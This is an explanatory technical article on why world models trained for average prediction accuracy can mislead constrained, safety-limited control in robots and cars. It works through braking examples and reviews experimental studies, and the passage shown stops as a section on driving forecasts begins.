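# Objective mismatch between likelihood-trained world models and safe control

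## What is a world model, and what does safe control ask of it?

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what happens next, given the current situation and a possible action. An agent, such as a robot, a car or a game-playing program, can use it to compare actions before taking one. Many papers call the same thing a dynamics model. Definitions vary, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance on a task. The practitioner's sense is the one that matters for control. In the standard form, given by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) in *World Model for Robot Learning*, the model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state or a sequence of future states. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards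 Safe World Models*, add the reward and a safety cost to the output, both of which safe control needs.

Engineers usually train a world model to predict well on average, then use it to find actions that earn reward while keeping harm below a limit. A model that predicts well on average can still lead to bad actions. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot approaching an obstacle that it can no longer see. If the model's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and the robot may have too little time to stop. This is an example of objective mismatch, the gap between what a model is trained for and what it is used for. Lambert, Amos and colleagues coined the term in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

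### The decision problem

Picture a wheeled robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward, through corridors with people in them. At each step $t$, perhaps ten times a second, the robot and its surroundings are in some state $s_t$: the robot's position and speed, and those of everyone nearby. The robot takes an action $a_t$, a setting of its wheels. A new state $s_{t+1}$ follows, partly by chance, since people turn and stop as they please. The probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ describes this transition. A policy $\pi$ is the robot's rule for acting, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. (A real robot sees only part of the corridor and has to build its state from past observations. The equations are easier to read if the state is simply visible.)

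Reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that measures progress on the task, say 1 on reaching the ward and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over a trip, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma=0.99$ in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours speed, and a robot that maximises only this return will pass close to people when that saves time.

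One could subtract something from the reward for every collision. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that it is often more convenient to state the reward and the limits separately, and their motivating case is an industrial robot arm that could injure people working near it. The standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a constraint cost $c(s,a)$, here 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit $d$. Write the expected return and the expected total cost of a policy as

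$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy that stays within the limit is feasible, even if it never delivers any medicine. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

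The limit applies to an average, so it is weaker than it may sound. Without discounting, and with $d=0.01$, a robot meets the limit if it touches one person on each of ten trips in a thousand, or if it touches ten people on one trip and nobody on the other 999. Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision a hundred steps into the trip counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Some formulations therefore give the cost its own discount factor, as *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* does (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025).

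Achiam and colleagues note that linear programming finds the optimal policy for this problem when the states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known. The hospital robot has many possible states and actions, and its transition probabilities are unknown.

### Putting a price on cost

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so a common approach turns the constrained problem into one they can handle. It puts a price $\lambda\ge 0$ on constraint cost, called the multiplier:

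$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)\Big].$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the inner minimisation can raise $\lambda$ without end and drive the score towards minus infinity. If the policy stays under the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda=0$ and the score is just the return. So the expression has the same solution as the constrained problem. In practice an algorithm holds $\lambda$ still for a while and trains the policy on the adjusted reward $r-\lambda c$, the form that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) writes out. Then it corrects the price:

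$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is an estimate of the policy's cost and $\eta$ a step size. Too many collisions raise the price, and a clean record lowers it.

Penalty weights are hard to choose by hand. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that a chosen weight has no straightforward relation to the cost that the final policy incurs, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. They also proved a result that supports adjusting the weights automatically. If rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare, the best weights give exactly the optimal value of the constrained problem, even though the problem is not convex.

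*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* overstates this result when it concludes that the procedure converges to the optimal policy, given unlimited data. The theorem equates two values, but a policy that maximises the multiplier-weighted objective need not keep the limit. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a small counterexample in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If the two regions have unequal multipliers, the best policy abandons the region with the lower one. If the multipliers are equal but below the value of the base, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If they are equal and above that value, the agent has no reason to return to base. If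 all three places are worth the same, every policy scores the same, including those that violate the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the multipliers while the agent operates, and use a policy that takes their current values as an extra input. The agent's behaviour over a long run then meets the requirements, although no single policy along the way has to.

### Reward value and cost value

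Both planning and policy training need to know how good or how dangerous a state is, counting everything that may follow from it. The reward value $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The cost value $V_C^\pi(s)$ is the expected future constraint cost, and *CSPO* (2026), a recent method for the constrained problem, defines it in just the same way with cost in place of reward. Since a discounted sum is its first term plus $\gamma$ times the rest, each value obeys a one-step recursion:

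$$V_R^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V_R^\pi(s')\big],\qquad V_C^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a)+\gamma V_C^\pi(s')\big],$$

where the action $a$ comes from the policy and the next state $s'$ from the transition probabilities.

Suppose the robot is approaching a blind corner. With probability 0.9 the corridor beyond is empty, and the cost value there is 0.01. With probability 0.1 someone is stepping out, and the cost value is 0.3. Nothing has happened yet, so the immediate cost is zero and the cost value at the corner is $0.99\times(0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.3)\approx0.039$. More than three quarters of that value comes from the less likely outcome.

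Learning algorithms use these recursions as training targets. Latyshev and colleagues, for example, train separate networks for reward value and cost value. Each network's target is the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate at the next step. If both values use the same discount factor, $V_R^\pi-\lambda V_C^\pi$ is the value of the adjusted reward $r-\lambda c$. An algorithm uses the world model wherever it draws $s'$ from the model instead of from the corridor.

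### Two ways to act with a model

One way is to plan at every step, which engineers call model predictive control. The robot runs possible action sequences through the model over a short horizon of $H$ steps and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, then checks where it has ended up and plans again. The search can be quite crude. In the cross-entropy method, which Murphy describes, the planner draws random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to those and repeats.

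To make this safe, the planner discards any sequence whose predicted cost is too high:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}}\ \hat J_R(a_{t:t+H-1})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat J_C(a_{t:t+H-1})\le d_M.$$

The hats mark the model's estimates, and $d_M$ is the planner's own threshold. Because a collision may happen just past the horizon, Latyshev and colleagues add the last predicted state's learned reward value to the reward sum and its learned cost value to the cost sum. They also vary the threshold, setting it to the average predicted cost of the sequences that a separately trained safe policy proposes. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies constrained planning to a model that works from camera images, and in one task the planner must keep a simulated arm's joint within an angle limit.

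The alternative is to train a policy on simulated rollouts. A rollout starts from a state, often one that the real robot has visited. The policy picks an action, the model produces the next state, and this repeats for some number of steps. The algorithm scores the rollout and improves the policy, and because the collisions are simulated, they hurt nobody. Dreamer is a well-known family of such methods. According to Murphy, its fourth version learned a model of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then fine-tuned a policy entirely inside that model. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies this approach to the constrained problem. It trains a robot policy entirely inside a video world model, using separate estimates of reward and cost combined through a multiplier. The policy acts on images and verbal instructions. Such training holds the imagined cost below the limit, but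 that may differ from the cost the same policy incurs in the real corridor.

A planner still uses the world model on the day of the delivery, whereas a trained policy may never use it again after training. Wang and colleagues observe that the policy can still retain biases learned from imagined experience. Some systems combine planning with a trained policy. The method of Latyshev and colleagues takes the planned action only if its estimated reward value is at least as high as that of the policy's action and its estimated cost value is no higher. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action.

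### What the model is trained for

All of this presupposes a model, and the usual way to get one is likelihood training. Some policy, called the behaviour policy, has driven the robot around and left a record of $N$ transitions $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$. Training picks the model parameters $\theta$ that make this record as probable as possible. Set next to the control problem, it looks like this:

$$\underbrace{\max_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)}_{\text{training the model}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ J_C(\pi)\le d}_{\text{using the model}}$$

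Lambert and colleagues also put the two objectives side by side, though their control objective includes only reward and no limit. The expression on the left contains no $r$, $c$ or $d$. If the model predicts a single next state $f_\theta(s,a)$ with Gaussian noise of fixed size, maximising the likelihood amounts to minimising the sum of $\|s_i'-f_\theta(s_i,a_i)\|^2$, which is ordinary least squares. An error of ten centimetres in the position of a parked trolley then counts as much as the same error in the position of a person about to step out. Each situation also counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the behaviour policy's data.

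Many models also predict reward and cost, and their training loss includes terms for those predictions. These terms reduce the mismatch but don't eliminate it, because they measure how accurately the model predicts reward and cost on recorded data, not whether a policy chosen with the model's help earns reward or stays within the cost limit.

Likelihood training has a respectable justification in the simulation lemma. If the model's predictions are close enough to the truth, a policy's return in the model is close to its return in reality. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, quote a modern version that bounds the gap in return using the model's average prediction error on the behaviour policy's data and how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy. The lemma also applies to a bounded constraint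 cost, where it bounds the gap between cost in the model and real cost.

However, the bound requires a very accurate model to guarantee a small error in return. Both of its terms grow with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. If rewards are at most 1 per step, so that no return can exceed 100, and the new policy is identical to the behaviour policy, then guaranteeing an error in return of no more than 1 requires an average prediction error of about $5\times10^{-9}$. This error is measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The bound covers the worst case, so a far less accurate model may do well in practice, but the lemma does not guarantee that it will. Wei and colleagues add that in a complex environment the prediction error may never reach zero, even with infinite data, because the model may be too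 small or of the wrong form. They also point out that the bound is useful only while the new policy stays close to the behaviour policy, whereas training usually aims to improve on that policy quickly.

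## Why can a model that is accurate on average fail at a safety limit?

The simulation lemma requires a tiny average error because an average can hide a large error in a few states. A car that has to stop in front of an obstacle is about the smallest example. Suppose it brakes at 8 m/s² on dry road, which makes up 98% of the recorded data, and at 2 m/s² on ice, which makes up the other 2%. The simplest world model predicts one number for every road. Least squares sets that number to the mean, $0.98\times 8+0.02\times 2=7.88$, and the mean squared error is

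$$0.98\,(8-7.88)^2+0.02\,(2-7.88)^2\approx 0.71.$$

At 10 m/s, a planner using this constant model computes a stopping distance of $v^2/2a=100/15.76\approx 6.3$ m and starts braking at that distance from the obstacle. This is enough on dry road, but on ice the car needs 25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 8.6 m/s.

A cautious model that predicts 6 on dry road and 2 on ice is wrong 98% of the time. Its mean squared error is $0.98\times 4=3.92$, more than five times the previous model's, but the car never overruns. It just starts to brake about two metres earlier than it has to on dry road.

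The comparison is a little unfair, because the cautious model can tell ice from dry road and the constant model cannot. Two more models make it fairer:

| Model | Mean squared error | Planned stop, dry (needs 6.25 m) | Planned stop, ice (needs 25 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 on dry road, 2 on ice | 0 | 6.25 m | 25 m |
| 7.88 everywhere | 0.71 | 6.3 m | 6.3 m |
| 6 on dry road, 2 on ice | 3.92 | 8.3 m | 25 m |
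| 2 everywhere | 35.28 | 25 m | 25 m |

Only the model with the second-lowest error is unsafe. If each overrun has a constraint cost of 1, that model predicts a cost of 0 per stop when the real cost is 0.02, so a planner with a limit of 0.01 would wrongly judge its policy feasible. A model that can predict only a single number is safe only if it predicts 2 everywhere, which makes its error fifty times as large.

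The constant model still fails if we add an error bar. The Gaussian that best fits these data has a standard deviation of 0.84, which puts braking on ice seven standard deviations from the mean. The model would assign a probability of about one in a trillion to braking that weak, although it happens once in fifty stops.

### Rare states carry little weight

If ice makes up a share $p$ of the data, the constant model's error is $36\,p(1-p)$. Reducing ice from 2% of the data to 0.02% lowers the error from 0.71 to 0.007, but the car still overruns by 19 metres on ice.

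Classifiers that predict danger have the same weakness. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, used data from simulated landers and walking robots, with more than 10,000 ordinary samples for each critical one. A classifier that labels every sample "safe" is right more than 99.99% of the time on this data. Bai and colleagues point out that the ordinary samples also dominate the gradients, the signals that adjust a network during training, and so bias the network towards that label.

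Rarity also makes the training signal noisy. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a task in which ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average and only add noise. They show that if one sample in a million is critical, including the ordinary samples multiplies the variance of the gradient estimate by at least a million. This result assumes that the size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is critical. They argue that collecting more crashes would not be enough, because training also needs near misses, in which the car did something right.

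In Atari games, a few transitions can account for most of the error in a world model's predicted return. *Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) used world models to predict sixty steps of play, then replaced some of the predicted transitions with real ones and measured how much the error in return fell. Replacing the few transitions around a reward or the end of an episode removed a median of 70% of the error, while replacing the same number of random transitions removed 17%. Pixel error was slightly lower on the frames around these events than on the rest, so it did not reveal the problem. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting transitions around rewards, since correcting the episode endings alone removed less than 1% of the error. A collision is also a brief event in a long rollout, but Liu and Tang did not measure constraint cost.

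### Squared error treats all state dimensions alike

An error in the predicted state does harm only through the decisions that depend on it. For a small error, the effect on the cost value is roughly

$$V_C(\hat s')-V_C(s')\;\approx\;\nabla V_C(s')\cdot(\hat s'-s'),$$

where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state and $\nabla V_C$ measures how steeply the cost value changes along each dimension. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this argument for reward value. If the value ignores a dimension, even a large error there is harmless, yet it still adds to the squared error. The slope also varies from state to state. In the braking example, an error of 0.1 m/s² shifts the planned stop by about 8 cm on dry road and by 1.25 m on ice.

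Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this by moving error between state dimensions while keeping the total fixed. Their agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Six of the twelve state dimensions mattered for the task, and the other six were distractions, such as a randomly moving object. They compared two models whose total errors were within 1% of each other. The agent reached the goal in 97% of episodes when the noise was only on the distractions, but in 37% when most of it was on the dimensions that mattered. Because the noise was artificial and the planner used only the relevant dimensions, some gap was bound to appear, but its size is informative. In a variant of the task, one of two goals was a deadly hazard, and a colour that had been a distraction now showed which one. Noise on that colour was no longer harmless.

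The problem is worse with images, because a hazard may fill only a few pixels. If every pixel has equal weight, a pedestrian who covers 8 pixels of a 64-by-64 image accounts for 0.2% of the loss. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes how a model trained with equal weights can leave out a small but important part of the state with almost no increase in loss, and tends to reproduce the large, static regions instead.

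### A model that is too small has to be wrong somewhere

The weights and the dimensions matter only when the model cannot be accurate everywhere, because the loss then determines where its errors fall. Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, isolated this effect in a problem with two states and two actions. They trained on the exact transition probabilities, so more data could not have helped, and they capped the size of the model's parameters so that no permitted model could match those probabilities. The likelihood-trained model led to a lower return than an equally limited model trained directly for return.

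The same competition for capacity occurs in models that reconstruct camera images. Most of an image is background that the controller ignores, and according to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), capacity used on the background worsens the reconstruction of the few regions that determine the control action.

A large model can fail in the same way if its input lacks the information that determines whether a state is safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter, which overrides the robot's action when it predicts a violation, had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With a world model trained on both colour and infrared images, the filter succeeded in all 20 trials. With colour images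 alone, it failed 85% of the time. A simple classifier reading the model's encoding of the colour image could still tell whether the wax was too hot with 87% accuracy, but this figure was inflated because most samples were safe. When safe and unsafe samples were weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the model without touch sensing had predicted a spill probability below 0.2. Half of the bottles in the training data were empty, so a model that cannot tell whether a bottle is empty should predict about 0.5 for a tilt that would spill a full one. Missing information alone does not seem to explain predictions that low.

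### Errors on the unsafe side cost more

Squared error also ignores the direction of a mistake. Suppose a gravel road allows braking at 4 m/s², so the car needs 12.5 m to stop. Predictions of 2 and 6 m/s² have the same squared error. If the model predicts 2, the planner brakes 25 m before the limit and the car stops with 12.5 m to spare, though the trip takes longer. If it predicts 6, the planner brakes 8.3 m before the limit and the car overruns it by 4.2 m.

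*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same two outcomes for safety filters, where a model error can make the filter too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. Liu and Feng find them in traffic prediction too, where overestimating the chance that another driver does something dangerous leads to timid driving and underestimating it leads to crashes. Too much caution is also a problem, since a car that braked for ice on every dry road would be safe but not very useful.

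Some engineers write the asymmetry into the loss. NASA specified one such loss for predicting how many more cycles an engine can safely run. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) gives the penalty as 6.39 for an estimate 20 cycles too long and 3.66 for one 20 cycles too short.

The direction of an error also matters in choices between close alternatives. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a network that replaces a table of scores for the advisories given to pilots. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time when trained with squared error, but 90–94% of the time when trained with a loss that discouraged errors in the direction that could change the advisory.

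### When does the problem vanish?

All of these difficulties disappear if the model class contains the true dynamics and unlimited data cover every relevant state. Likelihood training then recovers the true transition probabilities, which work equally well for any reward, cost or limit. In the braking example, a model that takes the road surface as an input and can predict a separate number for each surface learns the correct values, 8 and 2, whatever the share of ice in the data, provided it isn't zero. Ice still has a weight of only 2% in the loss, but this no longer matters because fitting the ice doesn't worsen the fit to the dry road.

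With finite data, rarity slows learning without preventing it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that train on one mix of situations and must predict in another, while the relation between input and output stays the same. If the model class contains the truth, then with enough data the excess loss in the new mix is at most of the order of

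$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, and the Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much an example from the training mix and from the new mix reveals about the parameters. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can improve on likelihood training by more than a constant factor. Apply this to the two-surface braking model, with equal noise on both surfaces and a test entirely on ice. The trace is $1/0.02=50$, so training needs fifty times as much data as it would if all of the data came from ice. With no ice in the data, the bound is infinite.

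Ge and colleagues argue that modern networks are so expressive that their model classes contain the truth, at least approximately. A result from Liu and Tang supports this. In the game Freeway, a model trained with squared error reproduced 9% of the reward events, while a diffusion network, which builds each frame by removing noise step by step, reproduced 94%. The same diffusion network trained with plain squared error reproduced 95%, so the weakness lay in the original network and not in the loss. But a better network was not always enough, since the diffusion model still missed most of the reward events in Breakout and Seaquest.

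Others doubt that the condition can hold at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, the real world is not among the hypotheses it can consider. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) adds that an environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it. These arguments have less force for a braking model, which needs to contain stopping distances and not the whole world. A more practical worry is that an approximately correct model may not be enough. If even the best available model is slightly wrong, the training loss again determines where the errors fall. Ge and colleagues proved that plain likelihood is then no longer the best choice in general, while a weighted version can be. Their main theorem also assumes a training loss with a single minimum, which deep networks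 generally do not have.

A large network may well satisfy the capacity condition for a narrow physical task, but the coverage condition will usually fail for the rare hazards that the limit is meant to prevent. Liu and Feng cite an average of about 100 million miles of driving per fatality for human drivers, and a sensible behaviour policy avoids the states in which a limit binds. In principle, an agent could allow for what it has not seen by assigning a probability to every possible model and planning across all of them. Wei and colleagues note that ordinary one-step transitions would be sufficient data for such an agent, but that keeping track of these probabilities is generally intractable.

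### A hazard with no cost attached

A controller with a perfect model can still be unsafe if its constraint cost omits a hazard. Suppose the car's model correctly predicts that the car will take 25 m to stop on ice and that a cyclist will be in the way. If the constraint cost covers only collisions with other vehicles, driving on has an imagined cost of zero, and the planner may choose it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) calls this a specification error and distinguishes it from cost underestimation, in which the designers specified the hazard but a wrong prediction makes it look smaller than it is. The constant braking model is an example of cost underestimation.

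A model that underestimates a cost and a specification that leaves out a cyclist can lead to the same crash, and Wang and colleagues warn that a collision by itself does not show which part of the system failed first. Comparing imagined cost with real cost can reveal the first error, because the real cost comes out higher. It cannot reveal the second, because both costs are zero even after the collision, and improving the model's predictions will not change that.

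The form of the limit can also be wrong. If designers cap the average cost when they meant to rule out a severe accident on any single trip, Wang and colleagues attribute this error to the criterion for choosing plans, however accurate the model is. A learned cost predictor trained on too few crashes on ice may output zero for a hazard that the designers did specify. This is a prediction error, even though it looks like a missing cost, and more or better-chosen data could correct it.

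## How well does prediction accuracy track control performance in experiments?

The braking car is an invented example with convenient numbers. To see how closely prediction accuracy tracks control performance in real models, Lambert and colleagues (2020) trained many models, measured both for each, and checked whether the two were correlated.

### Likelihood against reward

Lambert and colleagues used two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart must keep a pole upright for 200 steps, and the best reward is about 180. In half-cheetah, a two-legged body must run for 1,000 steps. The learning algorithm, PETS, fits neural networks by likelihood and plans 25 or 30 steps ahead with the cross-entropy method. The team collected 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models, averaged each model's reward over ten trials, and computed its likelihood on three kinds of data. The expert data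 came from near-optimal control. The on-policy data came from PETS itself, at the end of a run that had solved the task. The third dataset covered the whole range of states and actions, which for cartpole meant an even grid of 16,807 points, with seven values along each of five dimensions.

The correlations between likelihood and reward were:

| Data used to compute likelihood | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
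|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| On-policy | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rises in a straight line with likelihood, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there is no linear trend. Even the highest value here, 0.59, leaves about two thirds of the variation in reward unexplained.

In cartpole, likelihood is visibly linked to control performance when measured on expert data, but not when measured on the grid. A good controller keeps the pole near upright, so it visits only a small part of the state space. The expert data come from that part, so a low likelihood on them means the model makes errors in states where the planner needs it. Most of the grid lies outside that part, where PETS gathers little data. Its models predict those states poorly, but the size of these errors has little bearing on balancing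 the pole.

Half-cheetah does not follow this pattern. The correlation is strongest for on-policy data and close to zero for expert data. Lambert and colleagues attribute the expert result, in which the models form two clusters, to a failure in early trials from which the runner cannot recover.

Neither expert data nor grid data is very well suited to evaluating a model when there is a safety limit. Hazards mostly lie outside the states the expert visits, so a good score on expert data is little evidence that the model predicts them accurately. Grid data includes hazards, but mixes them with a great many states that don't matter.

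The correlation between prediction accuracy and control performance is weak partly because of how engineers usually measure accuracy. They compute the loss on batches of randomly shuffled transitions, where one outlier can dominate a batch, whereas a planner compares whole trajectories. When Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on unbroken stretches of trajectory, the on-policy correlation for half-cheetah rose from 0.49 (0.46 in the paper's main text) to 0.63. Larger batches alone raised it to 0.54. For cartpole, it barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.36.

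### The best loss and the best reward come at different times

Lambert and colleagues also tracked 50 cartpole models of each type during training, running the planner after every epoch, or pass through the training data. With probabilistic networks trained on the grid, reward peaked and then fell, while the validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 epochs. An engineer who follows the common practice of keeping the model with the lowest validation loss would keep one that controls worse than an earlier version. The error on on-policy data began to rise before the reward dropped, which Lambert and colleagues took as a hint that the mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks.

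They then searched for a model that predicts well but controls badly. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They used CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, to find changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except for one peak at step 25.

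This attack proves that a model with high likelihood can still produce a bad controller, but it does not measure how often this happens with ordinary training. But Lambert and colleagues also picked out ordinarily trained half-cheetah models that had similar likelihoods and extremely different rewards, and plots of the planned actions did not clearly explain the difference. The same kind of attack could presumably raise a constraint cost without lowering likelihood, but neither task has a constraint cost.

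### Re-weighting towards an expert

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions near an expert trajectory. They multiplied the loss on each transition by

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*},$$

where $d^*$ is the distance from the transition to the nearest of the 200 points on that trajectory and $c$ is a constant. They drew training sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions from a pool of 25 million spread evenly over cartpole's states and actions. The weighting raised the reward when the training set was small and made results more variable when it was large. Restricting the data to points very close to the expert trajectory backfired. The planner's random search strays from that trajectory, and a model with no data on the surroundings is then unreliable.

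The method requires the optimal trajectory before training begins, but finding that trajectory is most of the control problem. Lambert and colleagues suggest estimating the trajectory and the weights together during learning. They also considered weighting each state by its reward, which requires no expert, but expected this to favour states near the goal and neglect the ones that lead there.

Weighting transitions towards an expert could do harm when the controller must respect a safety limit, because it gives little weight to the hazards that a good expert avoids. With $c=1$, a transition at distance 3 from the expert gets only 5% of the full weight.

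The study provides only narrow evidence about safe control in general, because it tests one algorithm with one kind of planner on two simulated tasks and has no safety constraint. The training curves, the attack and the re-weighting used only cartpole. Lambert and colleagues called for tests with other algorithms, such as MBPO, which trains a policy on short simulated rollouts.

### Does the pattern hold in newer world models?

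More recently, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) also found that reward can fall while the loss improves. It used a Dreamer-type model and a planner on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Validation loss and even multi-step prediction error kept improving, while the planner's return could rise, peak and then collapse. The paper's first two versions claimed that a score computed without running the controller could identify good checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), but this claim was later withdrawn.

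How well accuracy tracks success also depends on how far ahead the agent must plan. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of LeWorldModel, which predicts a compressed encoding of the next image, on a navigation task. When the goal was near, success rose from 78% to 84% to 94% as one-step error fell from 0.83 to 0.41 to 0.12 times the error of assuming that nothing moves. When the goal was farther away, the most accurate checkpoint did worst. However, there were only three checkpoints, and they also differed in how much of the past the model could see, which might explain the result instead. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for the same model.

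*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) offers a partial explanation by splitting the error in two. Suppose a planner tries $K$ action sequences from one starting state, and the model's prediction for sequence $k$ is off by $e_k$. If $\bar e$ is the average of these errors, then

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\|e_k\|^2=\|\bar e\|^2+\frac1K\sum_{k}\|e_k-\bar e\|^2.$$

The first term is the error that all candidates share. The second is the error in how the predicted outcome changes with the action, and a planner relies on that change to tell better candidates from worse ones. Over ten epochs of training LeWorldModel on three tasks, the first term fell by 88%, 75% and 32%, but the second fell by only 22%, 30% and 1%. Total error fell by 82%, 68% and 28%, while the model's ranking of candidates improved less.

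When a model makes a similar error on every plan, it often still ranks them correctly, which is enough to choose the plan with the highest reward. But staying within a limit requires accurate values. Suppose three plans would take the hospital robot past a person at distances of 10, 30 and 50 cm, and the model adds 20 cm to each. The order is still correct, but a planner that requires a clearance of 25 cm will accept the first plan, because the model predicts 30 cm.

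Training a model to predict can also improve control for reasons other than better prediction. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) studied language agents that learn by predicting what they will observe next. When the researchers scored those predictions against the wrong observations, accuracy fell significantly, but the agents kept a substantial part of their advantage over agents without this training. A gain in task success is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the environment better.

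### When a better model stops helping

Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) also tested the link in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by replacing the learned model with a perfect one, the simulator itself. They studied value expansion methods, which run the model a few steps forward to improve the estimate of the reward value that the agent learns from. On five simulated control tasks, with nine random seeds each, agents with the perfect model learned only marginally faster than agents with the learned one. Even with the perfect model, extending rollouts beyond five steps helped little. Retrace, a method that uses recorded trajectories and no model, did about as well.

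*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024), an extended version of an earlier study, pooled results across the control tasks. Rollouts in the perfect model raised the best return by around 20% at most, and only when the agent used them to train its value estimates. Rollouts in the learned model brought no significant gain.

Palenicek and colleagues claim only that removing the small errors of current models brings little benefit, not that a poor model is harmless. They also left out methods that treat simulated transitions as real, since a perfect model obviously helps those. They measured performance by return, and a rare violation of a safety limit barely changes average return. A learned model could therefore match the simulator's return on these tasks and still miss the states in which a limit binds.

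### Forecasting and driving

Driving software often pairs a predictor, which forecasts where other road users will go, with a planner, which steers around them. The predictor is a world model of the surrounding traffic. Developers usually rank predictors by displacement error, the average distance between forecast and actual positions in recorded traffic.

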